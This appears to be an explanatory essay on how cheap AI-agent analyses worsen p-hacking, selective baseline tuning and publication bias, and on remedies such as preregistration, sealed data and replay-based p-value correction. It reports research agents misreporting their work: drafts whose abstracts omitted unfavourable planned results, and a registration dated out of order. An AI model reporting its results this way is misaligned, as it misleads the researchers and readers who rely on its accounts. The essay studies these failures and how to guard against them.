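A paper that proposes a new method usually compares it with an existing one, called the baseline. Suppose the two are equally good, and each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 20 configurations of the new method, keeps the best result, and runs the baseline once will find the new method ahead by 1.9 points on average. The researcher may not think of this as selection, since it is natural to keep working on one's own idea and run someone else's with the default settings.

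If some configurations are really better, the advantage grows, and part of it will survive on new questions. Even then, the higher score doesn't show that the new method is better, because the baseline might have improved as much with the same tuning. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report the expected best score as a function of how many configurations they tried. This uses the same best-of-*N* reasoning, with the observed scores in place of a normal distribution. Readers can then see whether one method scores higher however many configurations are tried, or only after a long search.

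The choice of harness can also favour one model and hide a large gap between two. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Devstral-2 scored 34.9% in the R2E-Gym harness, which DeepSWE-preview had trained in. In nano-agent, which neither model had trained in, Devstral-2 led by 32 points, 63.5% to 31.4%.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) looks for a similar problem in AI agents that test websites for security flaws. Papers on these agents often introduce an elaborate harness and a stronger model together, so readers can't tell which raised the score. The study ran ordinary coding agents, including Codex, on the same 104 challenges. These agents solved a large share of them, and newer models improved their results substantially, though specialised harnesses also helped.

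The study also found that repeated runs of the ordinary agents could match or exceed some published scores. This comparison favours the ordinary agents because it counts a challenge as solved if any run solved it. A fair comparison would give the specialised systems the same number of attempts.

### What changes when an agent does the tuning

An agent can write a new prompt, run the benchmark, read the score and try again all night. The gain from luck grows slowly after the first 20 tries, so the extra tries probably make the most difference to researchers who would otherwise have stopped after two or three. An agent told to improve "our method" will also spend all its tries on that method unless someone asks it to tune the baseline.

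Trying many settings is harder when a benchmark is expensive to run. One Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, so 20 runs would cost about $376,000. But a developer can tune on the free public games first and pay for only a few official runs. Other benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, cost very little to repeat.

A held-out test is still the best protection. Suppose 20 configurations have true accuracies that average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score also contains independent random error with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The winner will score about 65.5% on the tuning questions, but its true accuracy will average about 62.5%. Scoring the winner on new questions removes the three points of luck and keeps the 2.5 points of real improvement. This works only if the agent can't see the held-out scores while it is tuning. The research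 systems that Luo and colleagues tested didn't meet this condition.

Fixed budgets make comparisons fairer. The researcher can give the agent 20 tries for the new method and 20 for the baseline, and check the log to see that it used them. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench similarly set limits on computing resources for version 4.0, first running the tasks with ample time and memory and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. Equal budgets still favour the method whose scores vary more. If one method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the other's 1, the best of 20 gains 3.7 points for the first and 1.9 for the second.

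Researchers can also report the average and spread of all their runs, including those from abandoned configurations, instead of the best run. Rerunning only the winning configuration ten times on the same questions would average out random variation between runs, but the score could still be too high because the agent may have picked a prompt that happens to suit those questions.

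## How do publication incentives act when analyses cost almost nothing?

Researchers had reasons to discard null results long before coding agents existed. Selection on significance means that significant results are more likely to be published. A researcher who gets a null result might abandon the project, search for a specification that gives a significant one, or leave the null result out of the abstract. An editor might also reject a paper because its results are null.

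*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) measured how often political science articles report significant and null results. It used GPT-5 mini to extract information from 101,475 articles published in 156 journals between 2010 and 2024. In a validation sample, the model missed fewer features than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, 18% reported a null result, and only 1.7% reported nothing but null results.

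To estimate how many null results there should be, the researchers assumed that 75% of the hypotheses political scientists test are true. Based on earlier research, they assumed that the average power of a test (its chance of detecting a real effect) is 25%. With a 5% false positive rate, the chance that a test gives a null result is 1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 80%.

An abstract usually summarises several tests, so this 80% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7%. If a study runs five independent tests, all five will be null 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Briggs and colleagues calculate that, if every study with a significant result gets published, a study with five null results has only a 3.8% chance of appearing in a journal with a null result in its abstract. Even under more generous assumptions, with 50% power and half of all hypotheses true, about 20% of studies would have no significant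 results, still far more than 1.7%.

The data can't show where the missing null results went. Some presumably stayed unpublished, while others may have become significant through p-hacking. Briggs and colleagues cite earlier research on survey experiments that found null results were less likely to be published largely because researchers didn't write them up. Brodeur and colleagues found bunching in manuscripts before any editor had seen them, and they report that peer review did little to change the distribution of test statistics. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without review, while referees were more favorable to papers with significant results. Researchers may still have been responding to what they thought journals wanted.

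### False findings from honest agents

The file-drawer problem, in which null results go unpublished, gets worse when researchers can easily run more tests, even if AI agents run every test as planned and report every result accurately. Suppose researchers have 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and can test each one on up to 20 separate datasets, such as surveys from 20 countries. A test is significant 50% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. For each hypothesis, the researchers write a paper about the first significant result and don't write up the null ones.

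Suppose also that a publication is worth $10,000 to the researcher, and that finding and preparing another dataset takes two days, or $800 at $50 an hour. The first test has a 9.5% chance of being significant (10% × 50% + 90% × 5%), so it is worth $950 on average and the researcher runs it. A null result makes the hypothesis less plausible and lowers the second test's chance of being significant to 7.5%. That test is worth only $750, so the researcher moves on to another hypothesis.

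If an agent reduces the cost of an attempt to $100, the researcher will continue until a test is significant or the datasets run out, because each attempt is worth more than it costs. The chance of success falls after each null result, but never below 5%, and a 5% chance is worth $500.

| Maximum attempts per hypothesis | True hypotheses published | False hypotheses published | Share of published findings that are false |
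|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| 5 | 97 | 204 | 68% |
| 20 | 100 | 577 | 85% |

When attempts take little effort, the number of true findings doubles, but the number of false ones increases 13-fold. With unlimited attempts, every hypothesis would eventually get published, and only 10% of findings would be true, the same as the share of hypotheses that are true. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a specification search in which no null result is published until every specification has been tried.

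Running all 20 tests would be very useful if researchers published every result. A true hypothesis would be significant in about ten datasets and a false one in about one. If readers believed only hypotheses with at least five significant results, they would accept about 99 of the true ones and two of the false ones. The damage comes from selective publication, which is much more harmful when tests take little effort to run.

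Faster tests might also encourage researchers to try hypotheses that used to look too unlikely to justify two days of work. If only 2% of the hypotheses tested were true, 83% of published findings would be false even with one analysis per hypothesis.

*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* models a researcher who draws fresh estimates until one is significant or another draw would cost more than its expected gain. A second draw is worthwhile only if journals favour significant results strongly enough. When it is worthwhile, this kind of p-hacking always makes publication bias worse in the model. Lower costs reduce the preference needed, so AI agents could cause p-hacking in fields where a mild preference for significance used to do little harm.

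### Why a fixed number of robustness checks stops working

Journals often ask for robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with some choices changed. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres studied what happens to this requirement as analyses get cheaper. In their model, as dyb summarises it, a journal announces what evidence it will accept. A researcher then runs tests one at a time and stops when another isn't worth its cost. The researcher shows the journal the results most likely to secure acceptance, and the editor can't tell what is missing.

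Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* gives a simpler version in which every check is independent and either supports the hypothesis or doesn't. The table applies this version to a journal that requires five favourable checks. As before, 10% of hypotheses are true, and a check is favourable 50% of the time for a true hypothesis and 5% of the time for a false one.

| Analyses the researcher can run | Chance that a false hypothesis gets five | Chance that a true hypothesis gets five | Chance that a qualifying hypothesis is true |
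|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 10% | Almost 100% | 52% |
| 100 | 56% | Almost 100% | 16% |
| 200 | 97% | Almost 100% | 10% |

Five favourable checks are excellent evidence from a researcher who can run only 20 analyses, but almost worthless from one who can run 200. The editor sees the same five checks in both cases, so an honest researcher who ran 200 analyses, got 100 favourable results and showed five of them would look exactly like a p-hacker.

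Fishman and Sekeres propose that journals require favourable results in proportion to the number of tests researchers can run. If researchers can run 200, the journal might require 50 favourable results. A true hypothesis would average 100 and a false one only ten, so almost no false hypotheses would qualify. According to dyb's summary, the working paper proves that this works better than a stricter p-value threshold, which mostly makes researchers search for longer.

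Requiring more regressions soon becomes impractical. Fishman and Sekeres timed an automated reproduction at 14 minutes, compared with 40 hours for the fastest human reanalysis in a replication project, and concluded that testing had become about 172 times faster. The papers in their sample reported a median of 50 regressions. To keep false findings at 5% of accepted papers, journals would now have to require about 7,000. dyb stresses that Fishman and Sekeres present this number to show that counting checks can't work, not as a target.

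The figure of 172 is also uncertain, because it comes from a single timing and a comparison of whole reanalyses. If an analyst needs two minutes to change a line and rerun the code, the agent that Miao and colleagues used was only about 13 times faster. That would suggest requiring hundreds of checks, which referees wouldn't read either.

A more serious problem is that checks on the same data aren't independent. Fishman and Sekeres estimate that every 100 specifications in a paper are equivalent to about 85 independent tests, based on how closely each result resembles the previous one in a list. But this method could miss chance error that all the results share, and in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues the figure was only about 25 per 100. A journal could therefore demand hundreds of checks and still accept a false finding that comes from one unrepresentative sample.

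Sekeres also considers random audits, in which the editor chooses the checks from a list of reasonable analyses that the author can't alter after seeing results. With the same rates, one favourable audit would raise the chance that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 53%, and three would raise it to 99%. These figures don't depend on how many analyses the author ran, but they hold only if the checks are independent. Authors could defeat the audit by choosing the hypothesis, or drawing up the list, once they know which analyses will pass. Sekeres says the model does not solve that problem.

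Some journals might ask for more ambitious papers instead. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who can't observe researchers' ability and uses the scope of their papers as a signal of it. As research gets easier to produce, weaker researchers can more readily imitate stronger ones, so the editor has to keep raising the scope required. Beyond a certain point, the journal establishes less knowledge with the same amount of reviewing.

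Journals could also reduce the reward for statistically significant results. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) finds that when researchers can manipulate their results, a journal does best to publish some unsurprising ones, even though it would prefer surprising ones. The best policy in this model still allows some manipulation, because preventing all of it could make research too expensive.

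### How many researchers use coding agents?

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. While 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That figure was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Frequent use was also more common among early-career researchers, who are under the most pressure to publish. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents more than once a week, more than twice the share of tenured professors.

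These figures are only a rough guide. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, recruited respondents by offering them access to Claude, so the respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The question also left out people who used agents only through desktop apps, and adoption may well have grown since March.

In a survey, agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, a difference of around half a paper. They had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic suggests that the submissions may come later, or that agents help more with starting projects than with finishing them. Agent users may also have been more productive already. Since the survey didn't ask about the results in those papers, it can't show whether agents led to more selection of results.

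On a scale from 1 (less productive) to 10 (more productive), 88% of respondents rated AI's effect on writing publishable papers above 5. But 70% were more optimistic about this than about AI's effect on the social sciences as a whole. Anthropic suggests that these respondents may be worried about congestion or selective reporting.

In *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, health researchers Richardson and Spick (2025) blame generative AI, open datasets and cheap computing for large numbers of low-quality manuscripts. These manuscripts draw on datasets such as the UK Biobank and the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which give anyone looking for a correlation many variables to try.

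### Can cheap checking keep up?

In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, the political economist Andrew Hall is more hopeful because agents make research less work to check as well as to produce. He gave Claude his 2020 study of voting by mail in three US states. Claude reproduced all twelve coefficients in the main tables, collected data on newer elections and drafted a paper in under an hour, while the original study had taken several months. A doctoral student who audited the work found some mistakes, but Claude's data correlated above 0.99 with data collected by hand.

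Hall wants researchers to publish "living papers", with open code and data that others can modify and that update after each election or census. AI would confirm from the start that the code produces the reported results. If this became normal, readers could test a suspicious specification themselves instead of trusting the author's choice. Hall acknowledges that faster research could be less rigorous. His essay belongs to a series funded by OpenAI, though the publisher kept editorial control.

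Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in a 2024 experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT as an assistant. The AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and couldn't read the article, code or data themselves.

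| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37% figure is out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call it a lower bound. When Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave Claude Code the original code and data in 2026, it got over 93% of reproduction tasks right. It is more troubling that the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, despite having the same access to the materials. Newer models may be better at this too, but an assistant that speeds up routine work could still lead people to read the code less carefully.

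Reproducing a result is also very weak evidence that it wasn't p-hacked. If an author tried 200 specifications and published one, the code for that one will give exactly the published number. Someone has to run the alternatives to detect the selection.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to vary the analysis in 324 papers that relied on 13 natural experiments, events such as a change in the law that affect some firms and not others. Among claims the agents could reproduce, an average of 81% of results supported the claim under the paper's own specification. This fell to 64% when the agents changed one choice and 47% when they changed three or more. In 42% of cases, the original authors had not discussed the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claim. A low share of supporting results doesn't prove that a claim is false,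 since few findings would survive every defensible specification.

Checks like these cost little compared with human labour. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents took a median of 3.2 hours to assess how robust a management study was. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 just to reproduce one economics study by hand.

Somebody still has to decide which warnings matter. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) applied agents to medical research, and the agents flagged 55 of 579 reproduced findings as sensitive to analytical choices. Experts reviewed ten of these and found that in nine, the agents had not shown that a defensible alternative analysis would change the result in a way that mattered. The tenth needed further review. Ten cases are too few to estimate a false alarm rate reliably, but if most warnings are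 like these, expert time will limit how much checking journals can do.

Authors can use the same tools before they submit. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) warns that authors may tailor papers to pass automated checks without improving the analysis. For example, an author could run a journal's robustness check on ten possible papers and submit the one that does best.

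In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) accepts that automated checks can help reviewers but objects to using them to decide which research is good. She distinguishes basic integrity checks, such as whether the references exist and the code gives the stated results, from judgements about whether a finding is credible. In her blog post about the paper, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), she argues that people will be able to game any automated policy that decides which papers get attention. Journals should therefore state what they assume when they rely on such a check.

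People also need a reason to check published findings. In the example with 20 datasets, anyone could run all 20 tests for $2,000 and find out whether a published hypothesis was probably true, but the researcher who gains $10,000 from a new finding might gain nothing from checking an existing one. Hall saw the same problem with his own project. After he posted the code and data for the voting study, 70 people made copies they could modify. He asked Claude Code what they had added, and it found that "virtually none of them do anything". Hall blames the reward system, since academics still advance by publishing original papers and not by building on other people's code.

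## What can be fixed before the data are analysed?

Academics gain little from checking one another's results, so it helps to limit the choices authors can make after seeing the data. Preregistration does this by fixing the test before any results exist, which keeps the false positive rate at 5%.

A plan constrains only the choices it records. For a trial of an employment-support programme, the plan should state the hypothesis (the programme raises employment), the outcome (in work 12 months after joining), the sample (all 2,000 participants at all four sites), the model (a regression with controls for age and site) and the stopping rule (one analysis, once the 12-month survey is complete). It should also include a rule for deciding whether the estimate supports the hypothesis, such as "supported if employment rises and *p* is below 0.05". Claude Code often omitted or ignored this rule in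 the immigration experiment.

Each detail omitted from the plan leaves the analyst some freedom. If the researcher writes "employment" without a date and the trial has two follow-ups, the analyst can report whichever looks better. If the plan doesn't specify an outcome, the analyst can choose among all the measures in the trial.

Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This could be because preregistration reduces p-hacking or because more careful researchers choose to preregister. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that researchers find preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, although they recommend it overall.

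### A plan for an experiment on AI agents

Vaccaro wants researchers to preregister behavioural experiments on language models, such as her test of anchoring. She lists 31 choices that researchers could adjust until they get the result they want. Some appeared in earlier sections, including the prompt, the model version, the temperature and the parser. Others are easier to overlook, such as giving one experimental condition more reasoning tokens, or retrying failed replies only when retrying helps.

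Her template requires the exact model version, all settings, the full text of every prompt, and rules for handling refusals. If a language model scores the replies, the researcher must also specify that model and its prompt. Anyone planning a robustness check must list all the models and prompt variants beforehand and report every result. Designs with several stages are allowed if the researcher sets the rules for moving between stages in advance. One such rule might be to add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%.

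Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI shopping agent favours whichever product it sees first. The agent will choose between 1,000 pairs of household products, each shown in random order. A short version of the template might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The agent picks the first product more than half the time |
| Model and settings | One exact model version, default temperature, at most 300 tokens per reply |
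| Prompt | Full text attached |
| Sample and stopping rule | 1,000 listed pairs, one reply each, no early analysis |
| Unclear replies | Drop any reply that doesn't end in "A" or "B"; no retries |
| Test and verdict | Two-sided binomial test; supported if the first product leads and *p* < 0.05 |
| Robustness | Repeat with three attached paraphrases and report all three |
| Pilot history | Six prompts tried on 50 other pairs each; the registered prompt did best, at 58% |
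| Sharing | All replies and code |
| Declaration | Nobody has yet run the model on the 1,000 pairs |

The rule for unclear replies could change the result. Suppose 940 replies end in "A" or "B", and 495 of these pick the first product (52.7%, *p* = 0.11). The other 60 discuss both products without choosing one. A researcher with no rule might guess which product each of these replies prefers. If that adds 40 choices of the first product and 20 of the second, the first product's total becomes 535 out of 1,000 (*p* = 0.03), and the researcher can claim support for the hypothesis.

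Readers need the pilot history to interpret the 58%. With 50 pairs per prompt, the best of six prompts would average about 59% by luck alone, so the pilot is no evidence of an effect. Testing the winning prompt on 1,000 new pairs removes that luck. But if the prompt's wording itself pushes the agent towards the first product, the result will hold on the new pairs but not apply to other prompts. Testing the three paraphrases checks whether the result depends on the wording.

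Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it makes an unreported search easier. Readers could in principle rerun the experiment, but she doubts that busy reviewers would try many alternatives. She also concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about earlier pilots.

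### What a time stamp proves

The main weakness of preregistration is that an agent can run the whole analysis before anyone files the plan. A researcher with an existing dataset could have an agent fit 100 models in about 15 minutes, then register the most favourable one and run it again as if for the first time. The plan's date would be genuine, but the result would still be p-hacked.

People have always been able to cheat like this, but with an agent it can also happen by accident. A user might ask for an analysis plan, and the agent might run a few regressions while exploring the data. The user then registers a plan that already depends on the results.

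More secure time stamps don't solve this problem. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) recorded a hash of each plan (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) in the Bitcoin blockchain. Gracia points out that this proves only that the file existed by the recorded time. For three steps of the study, that time was 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, long enough for an agent to rewrite a plan. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), the plan's file date is about 35 minutes before the first main run, but a file date is easy to change on one's own computer, and the researchers didn't commit the file to version control until the next morning.

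Software can at least prevent an agent from changing its analysis plan once it is final. In *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for brain-imaging research, an agent turns a question into a plan, and the software freezes the plan before reading any outcome data. Fixed scripts then compute every number. But the software can't detect whether the user has already analysed the same scans in another program.

Such locks can also be incomplete. The software in *SlowLab* (2026) would not start the experiment unless 167 files matched their recorded hashes, but those files didn't include the preregistration documents. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes another brain-imaging platform, but demonstrates its fully sealed plan on only one public example. Conventional software ran that example without a language model.

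### Keeping the results out of reach

The surest protection is to register the plan before anyone has the data. However, a researcher who uses an annual survey may then have to wait a year for the next release, and new data can't answer a question about a policy from 1994. Registration also offers less protection in an experiment on AI agents, because the researcher can privately generate the data in minutes before registering. Researchers can avoid this problem by preregistering the experiment for a model that doesn't exist yet.

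If the data already exist, a third party could hold back part of them and run the registered analysis on that part. This reduces the sample, so a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full dataset has only a 51% chance in half of it. The third party must also run the analysis only once, since a researcher who can submit 20 plans can search the held-out data too.

Keeping data sealed takes more bookkeeping when AI agents help with the research, because any session might expose the data. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers logged which people and AI sessions had contact with the test questions. Before uploading their plan to a public registry, they searched the files for the text of every question. But the researchers held the questions themselves, so readers have to trust their log.

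Full session logs could reveal an early search, and Meta already audits sessions for requests to search for significance. But somebody has to read the logs, which may contain confidential data, and a researcher can omit a session or use another account. Even a conscientious team can have gaps in its records. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the researchers planned to see no results until all 60 training runs were complete, but their software evaluated each run as it finished. They disclosed this and acknowledged that missing records limit what anyone can now verify.

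A separate agent that sees the plan but not the results could write the analysis code and settle unclear cases without knowing which choice favours the hypothesis. This adds little expense, but the separation is easy to break. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes an attempt to have a model review a report without knowing its conclusions. The prompt left out the figures but listed files that contained them. Blocking access to the files would have been safer than relying on the prompt. A separate agent also can't tell whether the agent that wrote the plan had already searched the data.

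### Do agents keep to their plans?

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had Codex, running GPT-6.1-Sol, carry out five research projects without human advice. The agent chose each question, committed its plans before running the experiments and wrote a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the draft with access to all the records.

Two of the five drafts misrepresented the planned analysis. One project tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help match wetlands with similar water conditions, beyond what terrain and surface-water data already show. The agent had planned to repeat the test with shuffled summaries, which carry no information about each wetland, and had written a rule for interpreting the result. The shuffled summaries changed the results about as much as the real ones. The draft's abstract still reported an improvement, without applying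 the rule.

In the other project, on mapping small wetlands, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. The agent corrected both papers after the review, and concluded in the first paper that it had not established any improvement. In both cases the problem was that the agent wrote an abstract that didn't reflect the unfavourable results it had, rather than any fault in the planned analyses.

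Five projects by one model can't establish how often this happens. After seeing the results of three projects, Fujimura also changed the preregistered plan for the whole study by counting an earlier pilot and cancelling the last planned run, and reports this as a deviation.

Dong's studies of how well language models find errors in other models' work are a second example. Claude agents designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. One analysis was computed a day before it was registered, but the registration document gave the opposite order. Dong has since withdrawn that document. The agents also committed two amendments too late, one of them after two pilot readings that it was supposed to govern. But the paper does report that five hypotheses failed by the rules set in advance.

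Following a plan also doesn't guarantee that the work is correct. In one of these studies, the agents collected 384 readings about the wrong program. The automated checks passed because they tested only whether the program was the same in every condition.

Human researchers also deviate from their plans. *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether adding a fixed set of rules to a prompt reduces defects in generated code. Dhuri ran the experiment without a research agent, and the paper lists nine deviations. In one, 16 outputs were incomplete, 14 of them from prompts with the rules. This could have hidden defects and favoured the hypothesis, but excluding the affected pairs did not change the conclusions. The number of deviations reported can't show whether people or agents follow plans better, because it also depends on how carefully each kept records and how much each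 disclosed.

### Setting an agent to refute the claim

An agent can follow an honest plan exactly and still support a false claim, for instance because the groups it compares differ in ways nobody measured. Fa and Culjak argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that researchers should use agents mainly to look for ways a claim could fail.

A coding agent can run a program against tests, and each failure rules out a faulty version. But an agent that reanalyses one observational dataset makes no new observations, so extra models mostly add plausible explanations. Researchers often never run or publish the analyses that would have contradicted their claims. Serious attempts at refutation used to take too long for journals to demand them, but an agent can now produce them as quickly as the original analysis.

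Fa and Culjak conclude that an observational study should include its authors' best attempt to refute their own claim, and that reviewers should have agents try to refute it as well. A claim that survives should still count only as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

They cite POPPER, a system in which an agent runs a series of falsification tests and combines the results using e-values. An e-value measures the evidence against a null hypothesis and averages at most 1 if the null is true. If each e-value is valid given the earlier results, their running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 under the null, so the agent can stop at any point. This guarantee fails if someone leaves out unfavourable tests. POPPER uses only existing databases, so it can't run the experiments that Fa and Culjak consider necessary.

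One objection to the proposal for adversarial tests is that people can choose these tests selectively too. The proposal's own demonstration supports this objection. Two agents received the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods.

| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | *p*-value |
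|---|---|---|---|
| Find an association | -0.045 | -0.068 to -0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no association | +0.005 | -0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The second interval includes the first agent's estimate, although Fa and Culjak describe the conclusions as conflicting. The second agent had not refuted the association, because the analysis it found was too imprecise to detect it.

A determined critic can make almost any finding look doubtful by running many tests and reporting only one that fails. If an effect is real and ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will miss it. An author can do the opposite by choosing weak tests that the claim is almost certain to pass.

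Preregistering the challenges would limit both tactics, provided the plan also sets how precise each test must be and what result would count against the claim. Dhuri registered three "refuters" and reported their outcomes before the main results. But Dhuri chose the refuters, and one checked only whether the added rules had made the code significantly worse, which is an easy test to pass. A journal editor could instead pick the challenges at random from a fixed list, as in the audits that Sekeres proposed.

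Somebody still has to check that the author reports the outcome of a planned test. The shuffled comparison in Fujimura's wetland project was a good adversarial test. The agent planned it, ran it and got a result that undermined its claim, but the abstract didn't reflect this until a reviewer compared the draft with the plan and the records.

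## Can selection be measured and corrected after the analysis?

A reviewer can compare a paper with its analysis plan only if a plan exists. Often there is none, because an agent explored the data, picked an analysis and reported a p-value. Statisticians developed methods for measuring or correcting for this kind of selection long before AI agents, and each method requires different information about the search.

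### Methods that predate agents

Sample splitting divides the data in two. The agent searches the first half without restriction, and someone then runs the chosen analysis once on the second half. The p-value from the second half is valid however long the search was. In the null trials, this would have cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to about 5%. The method requires only an assurance that nobody, including the agent, saw the second half beforehand. However, each half has less power than the full dataset.

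A specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described in 2020, plots the estimates from a list of specifications in order of size and shows which choices produced each one. Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, runs the analysis under every combination of a set of reasonable choices. Both methods need a list of defensible specifications. Miao and colleagues point out that compiling this list by hand is laborious and limits the result to what one analyst considers reasonable.

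A journal could instead raise the bar for significance to allow for p-hacking. The difficulty is that researchers may respond by searching for longer. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, build this response into their calculation. In their model, a researcher collects one fresh sample after another until a result is significant or a deadline arrives, such as the end of funding. Let *s* be the chance that a single test gives a false positive, and γ the chance of finishing each further attempt in time. Once the researcher has a first result, the search ends in a false positive with probability

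*s* / (1 − γ(1 − *s*)).

To keep this at 5% when the completion probability γ is about 0.8, *s* has to be about 0.01, a fifth of the usual level. This raises the cut-off for a two-sided z-test from 1.96 to 2.57. McCloskey and Michaillat based γ on how studies in the social and medical sciences progress, so the cut-off reflects how people work.

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of completing each further attempt. At a cut-off of 2.57, it would still get a false positive about half the time, and the cut-off would have to be about 3.5 to bring the rate down to 5%. These figures are too pessimistic for an agent that reanalyses one dataset, because its tests overlap. But they show that the method requires knowing how long the search could have continued, and an agent can nearly always make another attempt.

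### Replaying the agent

An agent's search differs from a person's in that someone can repeat it from the beginning. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. In the simulated employment trial, their method works as follows:

1. The researcher writes a prompt without looking at the data. The agent analyses all 2,000 participants, reports a p-value and states which model it used and which null hypothesis it tested.
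2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of 200 participants and runs the agent's finished program on each. In some of them, the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported. These are the favourable subsamples.
3. A fresh copy of the agent, with no memory of the first session, receives the original prompt and one subsample. It explores those data and picks its own analysis. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of subsamples, both favourable and unfavourable.
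4. Each copy then reads the description of the original analysis and reports whether its own has the same model and null hypothesis.

If the copies pick the original analysis equally often in favourable and unfavourable subsamples, the result didn't influence the choice. The original p-value is too small if they pick that analysis more often in the favourable ones.

The subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets because agents notice discrepancies. In early runs, the agents saw that the number of participants didn't match the codebook and spent part of the session trying to explain the mismatch. The researchers therefore updated the codebook for each subsample. They also drew each subsample without replacement, since duplicated participants might change what an agent does.

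### Deriving the correction

Let *t* be the p-value that the agent reported. The question is how often the chosen analysis would give a p-value this small, when there is no effect, among the datasets on which the agent picks it. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(*p* ≤ *t* | picked) = Pr(*p* ≤ *t*) × Pr(picked | *p* ≤ *t*) / Pr(picked).

Under the null hypothesis, a valid p-value is at most *t* with probability *t*. The remaining fraction is the selection multiplier, λ, which is how much more often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favourable than it does overall. So

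corrected p-value = *t* × λ.

Suppose an agent reports *p* = 0.03. It picks the same analysis on 24.2% of the datasets where that analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less, but on only 10% of datasets overall. The multiplier is 24.2 / 10 = 2.42, so the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42 = 0.073, which is no longer significant.

The replays provide two rates, *a* for favourable subsamples and *b* for the others. The overall rate under the null hypothesis is *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*, so λ = *a* / (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*). The formula weights the favourable subsamples by *t* rather than by their observed share, because a real effect would make them more common than under the null.

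The correction doesn't require anyone to know which other analyses the agent considered, or why it rejected them.

### Results on simulated data

Gunsilius and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial selector with a known rule. The selector tested six independent outcomes and reported the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Without correction, this rule would produce about 22% false positives. With 200 replays per dataset, the corrected test produced 4.2% and agreed with the exact correction in 98% of cases.

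They then corrected the p-values of Luna's findings. Because the number of replays was limited, they counted a finding as significant only if the upper confidence limit for its corrected p-value was below 0.05.

| Data | Replays per finding | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 640 | 98% | 5.1% |
| Three published experiments, no real effect | 240 | 97% | 5.9% |
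| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% |

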